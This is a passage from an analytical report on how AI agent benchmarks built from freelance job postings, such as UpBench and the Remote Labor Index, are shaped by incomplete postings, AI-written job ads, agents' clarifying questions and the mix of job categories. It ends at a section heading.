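
Clients can leave things out of a posting because they expect to talk to the freelancer before the work starts. A model in a test usually has only the text, so anything the client forgot, got wrong or saved for later can change its score. Researchers can keep the gaps, fill them or discard the posting, and each choice produces a different test. Many clients now let an AI tool write the posting, which can make the text longer without adding any facts.

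### Which way the flaws push scores

The same flaw in a posting can raise or lower scores, depending on how researchers turn the posting into a test and grade the result. The directions of these effects given below are inferred from how the tests work, not measured.

| Flaw in the client's text | Lowers scores if | Raises scores if |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or file is missing | The grader expects the answer the freelancer got from the client | The grader accepts any reasonable guess |
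| Client and freelancer settled a requirement in messages | Graders compare the work with the freelancer's | The rubric comes from the posting alone |
| A tag is wrong | The model follows the tag and does the wrong work | A researcher writes an easier exercise from the tag |
| The budget is too low | A large job gets into a test of small ones | A weighted score counts a hard job as a minor one |
| The text describes a worker, not a task | The model answers with a job application | A researcher turns the text into a quiz |
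| The client has misjudged the problem | The model suggests something better and the rubric has no place for it | The model does exactly what the client asked |

Private messages could matter a great deal because there are so many of them. *A Little Too Personal* (2022) uses a large freelance platform's records of about 2.03 million messages for 56,222 projects posted in early 2010, or about 36 per project. Some of these messages went to bidders who didn't get the job, and habits may have changed since. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses more recent data from Freelancer.com and finds that clients opened a private conversation with about 7% of bidders. Jobs in that data attracted up to 50 bids on average, so a typical client talked to about three people. Neither source shows how many of these messages changed the work rather than the price or the start date.

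UpBench's experts couldn't read the messages between client and freelancer, so their rubrics omit anything the client added there. A model could therefore pass with work that the client would have sent back. In the Remote Labor Index, a model could instead fail for missing requirements it was never given, because graders compare its work with the freelancer's deliverable, which reflects the whole conversation. The index's notes to graders reduce this problem.

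Wrong tags do little harm when the model also gets the full description. They matter more in the Freelancer.com exercises, because Noever and McKee build some of the tasks from the title and tags. Such exercises, like the Celonis quiz made from a recruiting ad, are probably easier for a model than the actual jobs.

Job postings are hardest to grade against when the client has misjudged the problem. Suppose a shop owner orders a new logo because online sales have fallen, but the cause is a broken checkout page. A good freelancer might point this out. A model that just draws the logo still gets full marks on any test that grades work against the request as written, and its score overstates how useful it would be to that client.

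### UpBench's checklist of gaps

Yi and colleagues gave their experts six problems to look for when deciding whether a posting was context-complete:

- The posting mentions a specific number of documents, but the client attached only a few as examples.
- The work needs an account or system that outsiders can't open, such as the admin pages of a Shopify store or a private database.
- The request is generic and lacks details of the company, industry or situation.
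- A link or other resource doesn't work.
- The attachments are examples of what the client wants, not materials to work with.
- A product name, title, subject or similar detail is missing.

Confusing examples with materials is the easiest of these to overlook. A posting for a brochure seems to include what the job needs if the client attached two brochures they admire, even though the posting has none of the text or pictures for the new one.

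The checklist can catch visible gaps, but it has no entry for contradictions, like the one between "top banks" and "all banks", or for rules the client took for granted. For example, a client who wants a mailing list cleaned may not think to write that nobody should email the people on it. The checklist can also miss visible gaps, as it did with the medical blog post whose client had not yet supplied a topic.

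Researchers could test for gaps by experiment instead of relying on an expert's reading. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with well-specified tasks and remove part of the goal, constraints, inputs or context. They run agents on the shortened versions and label each gap outcome-critical, divergent or benign, based on how much the final results diverge. They have published 285 labeled variants.

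Builders of freelance benchmarks could also use the last step. If ten agents produce ten different price lists from one posting, the posting probably lacks the information needed to set the prices. An omission may be harmless if all ten produce the same list, in which case an expert who rejected the job over it would be discarding a usable task. This check would still miss a gap that every agent fills with the same wrong guess.

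### Choosing complete postings favors careful clients

A benchmark that keeps only postings with all the context needed to do the job over-represents clients who know what they want and can explain it, as well as work that is easy to specify. A client can describe a transcription job fully in two lines, but few clients could do the same for a brand identity. The scores therefore apply to well-specified jobs and probably overstate how well a model would do on a randomly chosen posting.

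Researchers who fill in missing details by hand can keep more jobs, but they replace the client's wording with their own. A client who writes "database" may want a spreadsheet, and working that out is part of the job. If an editor works it out first and writes "spreadsheet", the model isn't tested on that part. Editors also know how the work will be graded, so they tend to supply exactly the facts a grader needs, and the finished brief can be clearer than anything a client would write.

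This risk is smaller in the Remote Labor Index, whose editors could ask the freelancer, than in the Freelancer.com exercises.

### One vague posting, handled four ways

Here is a posting invented for this example:

> Update price list. I have about 200 products and a lot of the prices are out of date. Sample attached. Excel please. Looking for someone detail oriented. Budget $40.

The attachment is a spreadsheet of 15 products with their old prices. The posting has at least two of the gaps on UpBench's list, because most of the products and all of the new prices are missing.

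| Treatment | What the model gets | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | The posting and the 15-row sample | Whether the file opens in Excel and looks tidy |
| Complete it | All 200 products, a supplier's new price list, and an instruction to add 30% | All 200 prices |
| Discard it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Let the model ask | The posting and the sample, plus a simulated client who has the missing files and knows the 30% rule | All 200 prices, and the questions the model asked |

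Using the posting unedited can reward the wrong behavior. A model that makes up 15 believable prices might pass a format check, while one that asks for the new prices fails because it has delivered nothing. A grader could accept that request only if the rubric allowed it. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that UpBench's strict definition of a completed job may undervalue clarifying questions.

The completed version is a spreadsheet exercise that most current models could do. The researcher also invented the 30% markup. The real client may have wanted to match a competitor's prices instead.

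If the researcher discards the posting, the benchmark loses this client, and its score depends more on clients who attached everything.

Letting the model ask questions comes closest to what a freelancer would do. This version uses the same hidden facts as the completed version, so the difference between the two scores shows how much the model's score drops when it has to ask for them. Its weakness is that the simulated client knows every answer. A real client might not know which prices are wrong, and might be hiring someone to find out.

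### How agents cope with missing information

Several research groups have run versions of this comparison, mostly on software and other computer tasks rather than freelance postings. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks with complete instructions and wrote six weaker versions of each. Each version left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. One task with a missing goal names a file but doesn't specify what the agent should produce from it. A sales report task with missing context doesn't specify which source to trust.

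They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. They made three attempts per combination, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it finished the intended task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any it hadn't seen.

| Instructions | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions |
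|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents did better than the zero suggests. Those whose instructions left out constraints finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than agents with complete instructions, but they broke rules that nobody had told them about. UpBench's contact-list rubric can similarly fail good work because it checks for a summary tab that the client's description didn't request.

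The drop for missing context is more relevant to job postings, and it suggests how much the choice of postings could affect scores. If half of all postings lacked essential context, and a model did as well on each half as these agents did, it would complete about 48% of all the jobs but score 76.5% on a benchmark restricted to complete postings. This is only an illustration, because the real share of incomplete postings is unknown and Huang and colleagues removed information on purpose.

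Agents could have asked about the gaps, but they usually didn't. In three of the harnesses, they asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with weakened instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same models asked in 26.6%. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so a benchmark that lets agents ask questions should report both.

Nobody answered the questions during these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run containing a question with the average result for the same agent with complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have recovered over a third of the success lost when the goal was missing, but only about a sixth of the success lost when context was missing. This is an optimistic estimate of how much each question would help, because it assumes that one request gets the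 agent everything it needs. However, agents that asked more often could recover more.

Newer models ask somewhat more questions, though often not about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

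### Whether the answers help

Good answers to an agent's questions clearly help in programming. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real issues from Python projects, mostly bug reports. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary without most of the detail. Agents then worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full issue.

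In this last condition, the instructions required agents to ask questions. Their success rates were up to 74% higher, in relative terms, than when they worked from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The models asked questions much less reliably when asking was optional. Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and still asked nothing about 18% when told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions, even though it solved problems about as well as Sonnet 4 when forced to ask. All these models are old now, but the 2026 results suggest that agents still ask too rarely.

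More questions don't necessarily help. When forced to ask, Qwen averaged six questions per issue and Sonnet 4 about four, with similar results. Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to choose relevant questions that the user can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Beyond a certain point, extra questions often made no difference or made results worse. Freelance clients would presumably lose patience too, especially over a $40 job.

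These programming experiments probably overstate the value of asking questions, because the simulated users have a correct specification. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people. Their summaries were also often vaguer than real incomplete reports, which tend to include more error messages, code and links. The vaguer summaries leave more information missing, which makes answers look more valuable.

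The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* are less helpful. When an agent asked about an omitted requirement on an information task, it met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for agents working from the original requests. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. One more question or a quick look at the website would have helped. Freelancers also meet clients who are mistaken about their own material.

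### An experiment with AI-written job posts

A client who lets AI write the posting may think about it less. Wiles and Horton studied this in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), using a large randomized experiment on an unnamed online labor market. *More, but Worse* (2024), an earlier draft of the paper, describes the design in detail.

Between June 7 and July 20, 2023, the site randomly divided newly registered clients into two groups as they began their first post. One group got the usual form, while the other could choose to describe the job in a sentence or two and get a full AI-written draft with a list of skills. Clients could edit the draft or press buttons to have the AI shorten it, add detail or change the tone. The researchers recorded whether each client published the post, how long it took, who applied, and whether anyone got the job within 14 days.

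The current version of Wiles and Horton's study covers 180,324 clients and about 1.17 million applications, according to an online index of AI economics papers that carries a disclaimer about possible errors in its entries. The 2024 draft reported 181,962 clients.

About 75% of the clients who got the offer accepted it. Most published the draft without changes, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, which identifies the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results below compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, so the effect on clients who used the tool was probably larger.

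| Effect of offering an AI draft | 2024 draft | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a client publishes a post | Up 20% | Up 19% |
| Time spent writing | Down 40% | Down 44% |
| Chance that a post leads to a hire | Down 18% | Down 15% |
| Total hires | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The latest figures are consistent with each other. With 19% more posts, each 15% less likely to lead to a hire, total hires would rise by about 1%, which is too little to detect.

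Most of the extra posts came from clients who weren't very interested in hiring. Wiles told MIT Sloan that some only wanted to see who was available. According to the abstract on her *Works in Progress* page, the text itself accounts for up to a fifth of the missing hires, because the posts were more generic and gave freelancers less information. Freelancers' losses from wasted applications were six times the value of the time clients saved. The effects persisted after nearly the whole market had adopted the tool.

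### What the AI added to the posts

The 2024 draft includes one client's request and the resulting post. The client wanted an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business publications. The AI repeated the request in slightly different words, then listed the skills of an ideal candidate: Excel, working with large datasets, research, attention to detail and time management.

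The AI expanded the client's 23 words to 56, half of which describe the applicant. The post still doesn't include the search term, the list of publications or the period to search. The AI had no way to infer these details, but it could have asked for them. Anyone applying UpBench's checklist should reject both versions, although the longer one looks more like a finished specification.

Across all the posts, the median length rose from 56 words to 88, while the average rose only from about 98 to 100. Short posts got longer and very long ones got shorter. Some of what the long posts lost was surely padding, but some may have been detail that a careful client would have written without the tool.

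To measure how generic the posts were, Wiles and Horton converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated its average similarity to all the others. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average rose from 0.753 to 0.767 among clients who got the offer. That increase is a tenth of the range between the least typical post, at 0.67, and the most typical, at 0.81. The measure can't show whether facts are missing, because two posts could use the same stock phrases and still contain every detail a freelancer needs.

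Length also became a poor guide to how serious a client was. Without the tool, clients who spent more time on a post usually wrote a longer one and got more applicants. AI drafts were all roughly the same length, and the ones that clients had spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

Something similar happened with freelancers' cover letters. Cui and colleagues studied a Freelancer.com tool that writes them. After the tool launched, whether a client replied correlated 51% less with how closely the letter matched the job description, and clients relied more on freelancers' past work.

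### What this could mean for new test items

Wiles and Horton studied hiring and didn't give the posts to AI models as tasks, so everything here about benchmarks is inference. Their results matter most for tests built from recent postings, such as UpBench, which Upwork plans to keep refreshing with new jobs. The Freelancer.com collection that Noever and McKee used dates from 2022, before the experiment.

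Benchmarks that use postings without checking for a hire would include more jobs that no client seriously intended to pay for. UpBench includes fewer of these because it uses only paid jobs, but the posting for a paid job can still lack details. The client with the search term, for example, may have hired someone and explained the rest in a message.

AI drafts could also make completeness harder to judge. A researcher who uses length or neat formatting as a sign of a good posting would accept more vague ones, and so might a screening program like the one in the early version of UpBench's pipeline. Those vague postings would lower scores for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities. If strict experts rejected them all, the remaining jobs would come increasingly from clients who wrote their own posts or edited the drafts carefully, and scores would probably rise.

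An AI-written draft can also include requirements the client never thought of. If the AI adds a summary report to a data-entry job and the client posts the draft without reading it, an expert writing a rubric cannot tell whose idea the report was. The benchmark would then partly measure how well one model meets requirements that another model added.

Posts from clients who got the offer also listed about 7% more skill tags for software jobs and 9% fewer for administrative ones, according to the 2024 draft. Exercises written from those tags could therefore change even if clients wanted the same work.

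These problems may be smaller with current tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo worked from a sentence or two without prompting the client for more detail. A newer system that prompted for the search term and the list of publications before drafting could produce more complete postings than clients write alone. Models tested on those postings would do better, but the postings would be a worse guide to how people explain what they want in their own words.

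A marketplace could measure the effect directly. Wiles and Horton's platform recorded what clients typed, the draft they received and the text they published. Running the same agents on all three versions of a job, and grading their work with the same rubric, would show how the extra words affect the agents' scores.

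## Which kinds of work end up in the tests

A model's overall score on a benchmark depends on how much of each kind of work the benchmark contains. In UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the software jobs on its first attempt but only 17% of the translation jobs. It would have scored lower overall if the benchmark had included more translation jobs and fewer software jobs.

Every benchmark built on freelance work uses jobs that its builders could get and grade, rather than a random sample of a marketplace's jobs. As a result, the benchmarks contain very different mixes of work.

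| Test | Items | Main kinds of work | What shaped the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Over 1,400 | Software | The builders wanted only software |
| Freelancer.com exercises | 1,115 | Data cleaning, web scraping, statistics, small scripts | One category of postings, answers a program can check |
| UpBench | 322 | Engineering and architecture (28%), sales and marketing (18%), accounting and consulting (16%), writing (13%) | Simple fixed-price jobs with complete postings |
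| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Mostly video, 3D, design and audio | One recruiting post per eligible subcategory, work that graders can view in a browser |
| Tendem | 94 | Contact lists and similar records (29%), market research reports (19%) | The builders' choice of common categories |

The kinds of work in these tests barely overlap. Design dominates the Remote Labor Index but has no category in UpBench, and the Freelancer.com exercises contain neither design nor translation. A model's scores on two of these tests therefore measure its performance on different work, and the tests also differ in difficulty and grading.

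### How the filters produced these mixes

Noever and McKee drew their exercises from a collection of Freelancer.com postings that covers only data analysis, which largely determined the kinds of work in their tests. Automatic marking also favored jobs with one correct output, so cleaning a spreadsheet was easier to turn into an exercise than advising a client on how to interpret the results.

UpBench covers eight of Upwork's twelve main categories, leaving out design and creative work, IT and networking, customer service, and legal work. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled jobs for feasibility and did not try to mirror the marketplace. They don't explain each omission, but their rules suggest some reasons. Design is hard to grade with criteria that exclude taste, IT jobs often need access to a client's systems, and legal documents contain a lot of personal data.

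The rule against hourly jobs probably kept much customer service work out of the tests. Ovcharenko (2026), in *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, reports that 72% of customer service postings are hourly. Ovcharenko founded GigRadar, which sells software for finding and bidding on Upwork jobs, and the report uses the company's collection of public postings. The rule also excludes a large part of the market across all fields. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that 39% of 2.26 million Upwork contracts were hourly.

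The hourly rule can't fully explain the mix of jobs, though. Accounting postings are 73% hourly, slightly more than customer service postings, yet 51 of UpBench's 322 jobs are in accounting and consulting.

Engineering and architecture supplies 91 tasks, more than any other category, mostly in civil, structural, electrical and electronic engineering. The completeness check may have favored these postings, because a client who needs an engineering drawing often has to attach measurements and sketches to get a sensible bid.

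The mix of work in the Remote Labor Index depends partly on how its projects were recruited. Because Mazeika and colleagues posted only one recruiting job for each of 43 eligible subcategories, the number of projects in each depended on who replied, what they were willing to sell and what passed review. The final set covers 23 subcategories, so at least 20 of the eligible ones are missing.

Excluding most paid writing and back-end development (the part of a website that runs on a server) also pushed the mix toward visual work.

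### What clients post on Upwork

Independent counts give a rough idea of which jobs clients post. Ovcharenko counted 448,118 Upwork postings between April and June 2026. Of these, 81,292 (18%) had the tag "video editing", and only 7,299 had the tag "videography", which involves filming as well as editing.

Software makes up 6% of UpBench but at least 19% of postings, as estimated from figures in the same report. Total postings fell by about 74,000 from the previous quarter, and web, mobile and software development accounted for roughly 24,500 of that loss. No category fell by more than 22.1%. If software fell by that much, it went from about 111,000 postings to 86,000, or 19% of the market. If it fell by a smaller percentage, it must have started with more postings, so its share was larger. The share would be about a third if software fell at the same rate as the market.

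Freelancers' profiles give another comparison. ENTEEF's *Global Freelancer Market Report* (2025), from a project hosted by Krakow University of Economics, sorted 10,000 Upwork profiles by field.

| Field | UpBench jobs | Upwork profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Design and creative | 0% | 32.5% |
| Sales and marketing | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Software and web development | 5.9% | 24.8% |
| Everything else | 75.8% | 16.7% |

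The profile data count people rather than jobs, and a busy transcriber may complete more jobs in a month than an app developer does in a year. The project also used ChatGPT to help classify the profiles, and its fields may not match Upwork's exactly. But engineering alone makes up 28% of UpBench, while all the fields outside the three largest together account for only 16.7% of the profiles. Classification errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

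### The Remote Labor Index's claim to resemble Upwork

Mazeika and colleagues admit that cleaning slightly changed their mix of projects, but they call the result a "highly representative and challenging sample of remote knowledge work". They base this mainly on how varied the projects were and how long they took.

To show that their projects are varied, Mazeika and colleagues compare them with the spread of Upwork's category names. This gives a subcategory with tens of thousands of jobs the same weight as one with a few hundred, and they acknowledge that actual job counts lean more toward software. The comparison supports their more modest claim that earlier agent benchmarks concentrated too heavily on programming, web research and writing, but it can't show that the index contains each kind of work in the right proportion.

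The evidence on completion times is thin. The Upwork comparison uses 275 jobs by 60 freelancers, an average of between four and five each. One person's jobs tend to resemble each other, so these are less informative than 275 jobs by different people would be. The average completion time is also sensitive to a few very long projects. Even if the hours matched perfectly, the types of work could differ, since an animation and a database can take equally long.

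Judging by price, the index's projects seem larger than most fixed-price jobs on Upwork. Their mean cost is $632.60 and their median is $200, which is higher than the median fixed budget in every Upwork category in Ovcharenko's figures. Legal work has the highest median there, at $188, followed by software at $163, while translation is at $36. The two sets of prices aren't quite comparable, because Ovcharenko counts the budgets that clients post, while the index uses costs reported by the professionals, often for work done several years ago.

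It's unclear whether a mix of jobs closer to Upwork's would raise or lower the scores. Adding back-end development and copywriting would probably raise them, since models are good at code and text, but adding tutoring, team projects and jobs with constant client contact might lower them. So Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the index is not an estimate of the share of Upwork jobs it could complete.

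### UpBench results by category

UpBench reports results for each category, so its mix of jobs is easier to examine. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the completion rate on the first attempt, then the rate after one round of human feedback. The job counts for software and admin support are inferred from the published rates and the total of 322 jobs.

| Category | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
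|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software | 19 | 68%, 84% | 58%, 74% | 53%, 63% |
| Data science and analytics | 14 | 64%, 93% | 57%, 57% | 50%, 57% |
| Engineering and architecture | 91 | 56%, 60% | 33%, 56% | 30%, 51% |
| Writing | 43 | 51%, 61% | 4%, 16% | 14%, 31% |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32%, 47% | 17%, 31% | 7%, 24% |
| Accounting and consulting | 51 | 31%, 42% | 15%, 24% | 21%, 31% |
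| Admin support | 33 | 21%, 27% | 6%, 15% | 6%, 18% |
| Translation | 12 | 17%, 33% | 25%, 42% | 8%, 17% |

All three models did best in software and data science. They scored low in admin support, which is more surprising because the category is largely data entry and transcription, work that many people would expect AI to do well. The agents' limited tools may be part of the reason, since an agent that can read only text attachments can't transcribe a recording or copy figures from a photograph.

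The small categories give only rough estimates. Claude completed two of the 12 translation jobs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Gemini completed three, so its apparent lead is only one job.

Gemini and GPT-5 were practically tied overall but differed by category. Gemini completed about ten sales jobs and two writing jobs, while GPT-5 completed about four sales jobs and six writing jobs. Gemini would have come out ahead on a benchmark of mostly sales jobs, and GPT-5 on one of mostly writing jobs.

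The category results don't add up to the published totals. Claude's category rates imply 139 completed jobs, or 43.2%, but Yi and colleagues report 39.8%, or 128 jobs. That gap is far too large to come from rounding. Gemini's category rates imply about 23% against a reported 19.9%, and GPT-5's imply about 21% against 19.6%.

The most likely explanation is that the paper combines results from two versions of the benchmark. The December 2025 revision reports larger gains from feedback than the initial release, so at least some of the results changed. A caption in the revised paper also refers to nine job categories, although the paper lists eight. Alternatively, the category rates may leave out some crashed attempts, which would make them higher. Until Upwork publishes results for each job, the category rates are best treated as approximate.

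### Reweighting Claude's score

The score for a different mix of jobs is the average of the categories' completion rates, weighted by each category's share of the jobs. The examples below use Claude's first-attempt rates.

| Task mix | Claude's overall score |
|---|---|
| UpBench's own mix | 43% |
| All eight categories equal | 43% |
| Upwork profiles, leaving out design | 47% |
| Half software, the rest equal | 54% |
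| Half translation and admin support, the rest equal | 35% |

The mix based on profiles uses ENTEEF's shares. Without design, sales and marketing makes up 38.5% of the total and software 36.7%. The other six categories split the remaining 24.8% equally, and Claude averages 40% across them. Claude's overall score is about 47%, of which sales and marketing contributes 12.4 percentage points, software 25.1 and the other six categories 9.9.

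This score is four points higher than the one with UpBench's own mix, but less certain, because software now carries more than a third of the weight and Claude's software rate comes from only 19 jobs. The margin of error grows from about five points either way to about nine, so the four-point increase means little. Even after reweighting corrects a benchmark's proportions, having very few jobs in an important category leaves the score uncertain.

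Reweighting also can't make up for a missing category. Design accounts for nearly a third of the profiles, but UpBench has no design category. Claude's score for the full mix would be 32% if it failed every design job and 54% if it did as well in design as in software. This 22-point range is much wider than the effect of reweighting the categories UpBench does have.

A test builder who wanted a representative score could collect about 50 jobs in each main category and weight the results by recent job counts. This would give every category a usable estimate, and anyone could update the weights later without running the models again. Drawing 400 jobs at random would give the right proportions on average, but might include only a few translation jobs.

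### How demand has changed since ChatGPT

The right weight for each kind of work also changes over time. Researchers have used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to study how AI affects demand for freelancers. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023, in which postings for jobs that seemed easy to automate fell by 21% relative to those for manual-intensive work.

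Siddiq and Zhang studied the contracts of 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Contracts are better evidence of demand than postings. They gave each line of work an exposure score, which is the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time without losing quality. Translation has the highest score on Upwork, at 0.80, while audio production scores zero.

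Since ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed fields have fallen by about 7.0% relative to unexposed ones. In the last four quarters of the study, the difference was 9.6%, so the effect was still growing more than three years later. Clients in exposed fields also began to rely more on price and less on freelancers' qualifications and reputation.

Both figures are relative, so they don't show how much total demand fell. The study also leaves out freelancers who joined after 2022 or closed their accounts before March 2026. If translators left Upwork more often than sound engineers did, the true difference is probably larger.

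The exposure scores may cause another underestimate. Graphic design and audio production score zero because the scores measure the help available from a language model alone. But other AI tools can now make images and edit sound, and some of the first successes in the Remote Labor Index were in these fields. If AI also reduced demand in the comparison group, which is assumed to be unaffected, the measured difference would be too small.

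Demand has fallen in some of the fields where UpBench's agents performed badly. Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork projects, found that writing projects fell by 32% in 2025, according to Mediabistro's *Go Freelance*. Translation projects fell by 20% in the same count, according to 虎嗅网. GPT-5 completed only 14% of UpBench's writing jobs on its first attempt and 8% of its translations.

Clients who use AI themselves don't apply UpBench's rubrics, and an imperfect machine translation may be enough for someone who only needs to understand a German contract. Some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI. But a low completion rate for a kind of work in UpBench is not good evidence that clients will keep hiring people to do it.

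### Whether the easy jobs are disappearing

If clients give AI their easiest jobs and hire people for the rest, new postings should become harder on average. Upwork's data suggest this is happening. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (June 2025) reported, based on these data, that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while increasing demand for AI-related jobs. According to 虎嗅网, entry-level projects fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects.

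Ovcharenko found the opposite pattern in the second quarter of 2026.

| Type of posting | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Fixed price, under $100 | Down 12.2% |
| Fixed price, over $5,000 | Down 18.8% |
| Entry level | Down 10.9% |
| Expert level | Down 19.1% |
| All postings | Down 14.2% |

The two sets of figures cover different periods, so both could be right. Entry-level work may have fallen sharply over the winter and then more slowly in the spring. Clients also choose the entry-level label themselves, and a low-paying job isn't necessarily easy.

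The number of postings may also be a misleading measure of how much cheap work clients pay for. Upwork became available inside ChatGPT in April 2026 and Claude in June, and clients can now draft a post in either. The share of postings from first-time clients rose by 2.2 percentage points that quarter, to 34.6%. In Wiles and Horton's experiment, AI drafting attracted more clients who never hired anyone. If many of the new clients posted without hiring, the number of cheap postings could stay steady while the number of cheap paid jobs fell.

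In Ovcharenko's figures, postings for work delivered as a digital file fell by 19.9%, while postings that needed a live person, such as a caller or a camera operator, fell by only 1.6%. Presentation design fell by 38.9% and data visualization by 34.1%. Benchmarks depend on deliverables that a grader can open, so they mainly test the part of the market that is shrinking fastest. AI may not be the main cause of the decline. Postings from France fell by 31.3% while those from Pakistan rose by 6.3%, and Ovcharenko thinks this fits economic conditions in wealthy countries better than automation.

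The content of jobs is changing as well. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that requests for AI have spread to more fields, that clients are bundling tasks differently, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers. According to 虎嗅网, the number of generative AI and creative contracts on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, but average earnings per contract fell by 13%. AI projects could still have larger budgets than other projects, but smaller budgets than they used to have.

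Jobs that combine several kinds of work are hard to place in a benchmark organized by category. If a client wants market research, a chatbot trained on the results, and a video advertising the chatbot, the posting still goes in one category. A test could therefore keep the same number of jobs in each category for years while the work those jobs involve changed substantially.

### Refreshed tests and fixed tests

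Changes in the category shares alone would hardly affect UpBench's scores. Suppose writing jobs in the benchmark fell by 32% and translation jobs by 20%, as they did on Upwork in 2025, and nothing else changed. Claude's score would fall from 43.2% to 43.0%, because its score on writing jobs is close to its average and the benchmark has few translation jobs.

Changes within a category could matter much more. Suppose a benchmark has 100 writing jobs, 60 easy and 40 hard, and a model completes 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for a score of 56%. A year later, clients do half of the easy jobs themselves with AI, so a new sample has 30 easy jobs for every 40 hard ones. The same model now scores 46%. A newer model that scored 56% on the new sample would appear to be no improvement, although it would be 10 points better than the old model on the same jobs.

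Upwork plans to refresh UpBench with new jobs. It won't run out of them, since UpBench needs only a few hundred and Ovcharenko counted 146,860 fixed-price postings under $500 in the second quarter of 2026. But scores from a new batch won't be directly comparable with scores from an old one. The simplest solution is to run one old model on every new batch. If Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by ten points with the same tools and grading standards, the new jobs would be harder for it by about that much.

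A fixed test avoids this because it gives every model the same jobs. Its scores can reliably show progress, but the jobs gradually become less typical of what clients want. Among the Remote Labor Index projects whose completion dates Mazeika and colleagues know, most were finished in the five years before the benchmark's release. Some therefore predate ChatGPT, and clients might now do some of this work themselves or order it differently. Rising scores on the index could partly reflect progress on jobs that fewer people now pay freelancers to do.

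Builders could keep both a fixed test set for comparing models over time and a recent one for estimating what models can do on today's marketplace. This would cost more, especially with human graders.

### How far freelance work represents work in general

Even a perfect sample of Upwork postings would cover only a small part of the economy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with employment in the United States. A language model matched each task to occupations in O\*NET, and people who checked a sample agreed with about 90% of the matches.

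Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks they studied concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field that employs only 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most tasks in both fields are digital. The researchers think benchmark builders favor work with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Similar pressures shaped the freelance benchmarks.

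The freelance tests fill an important gap in architecture and engineering, which made up only 0.7% of the roughly 19,000 examples in the study, or about 130 tasks across all 43 benchmarks. UpBench, which wasn't one of those benchmarks, has 91 jobs in this field. An engineering firm would learn more from those jobs than from most of the coding benchmarks that AI companies usually report. However, UpBench doesn't help with legal work, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out project management.

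Wang and colleagues also counted how many of O\*NET's 23 broad job families each benchmark covers. SWE-Lancer covers two, the Remote Labor Index five and GDPval eleven. All 43 benchmarks together cover only 13. The full Remote Labor Index would probably cover more than five, because Wang and colleagues had only nine public projects from its set of 240. A single matching task is enough for a family to count as covered, so the measure shows breadth but not whether each family has the right share of tasks.

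Freelance marketplaces can't supply much of the missing kinds of work, because clients don't go to Upwork for a nurse, a bus driver or a cook. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, which the benchmarks in the study largely left out. Freelancers do talk to clients, but UpBench and the Remote Labor Index remove nearly all of that contact.

Upwork freelancers also work in a different labor market from the American employees in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Of the 10,000 profiles that ENTEEF examined, 36.8% belonged to people in Pakistan, 21.3% to people in India, and only 9.9% to people in the United States. When an agent matches a freelancer's logo or spreadsheet, the work it could replace is therefore more likely to be done in Pakistan than in the United States.

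## What the price of a job measures when it is used as a score

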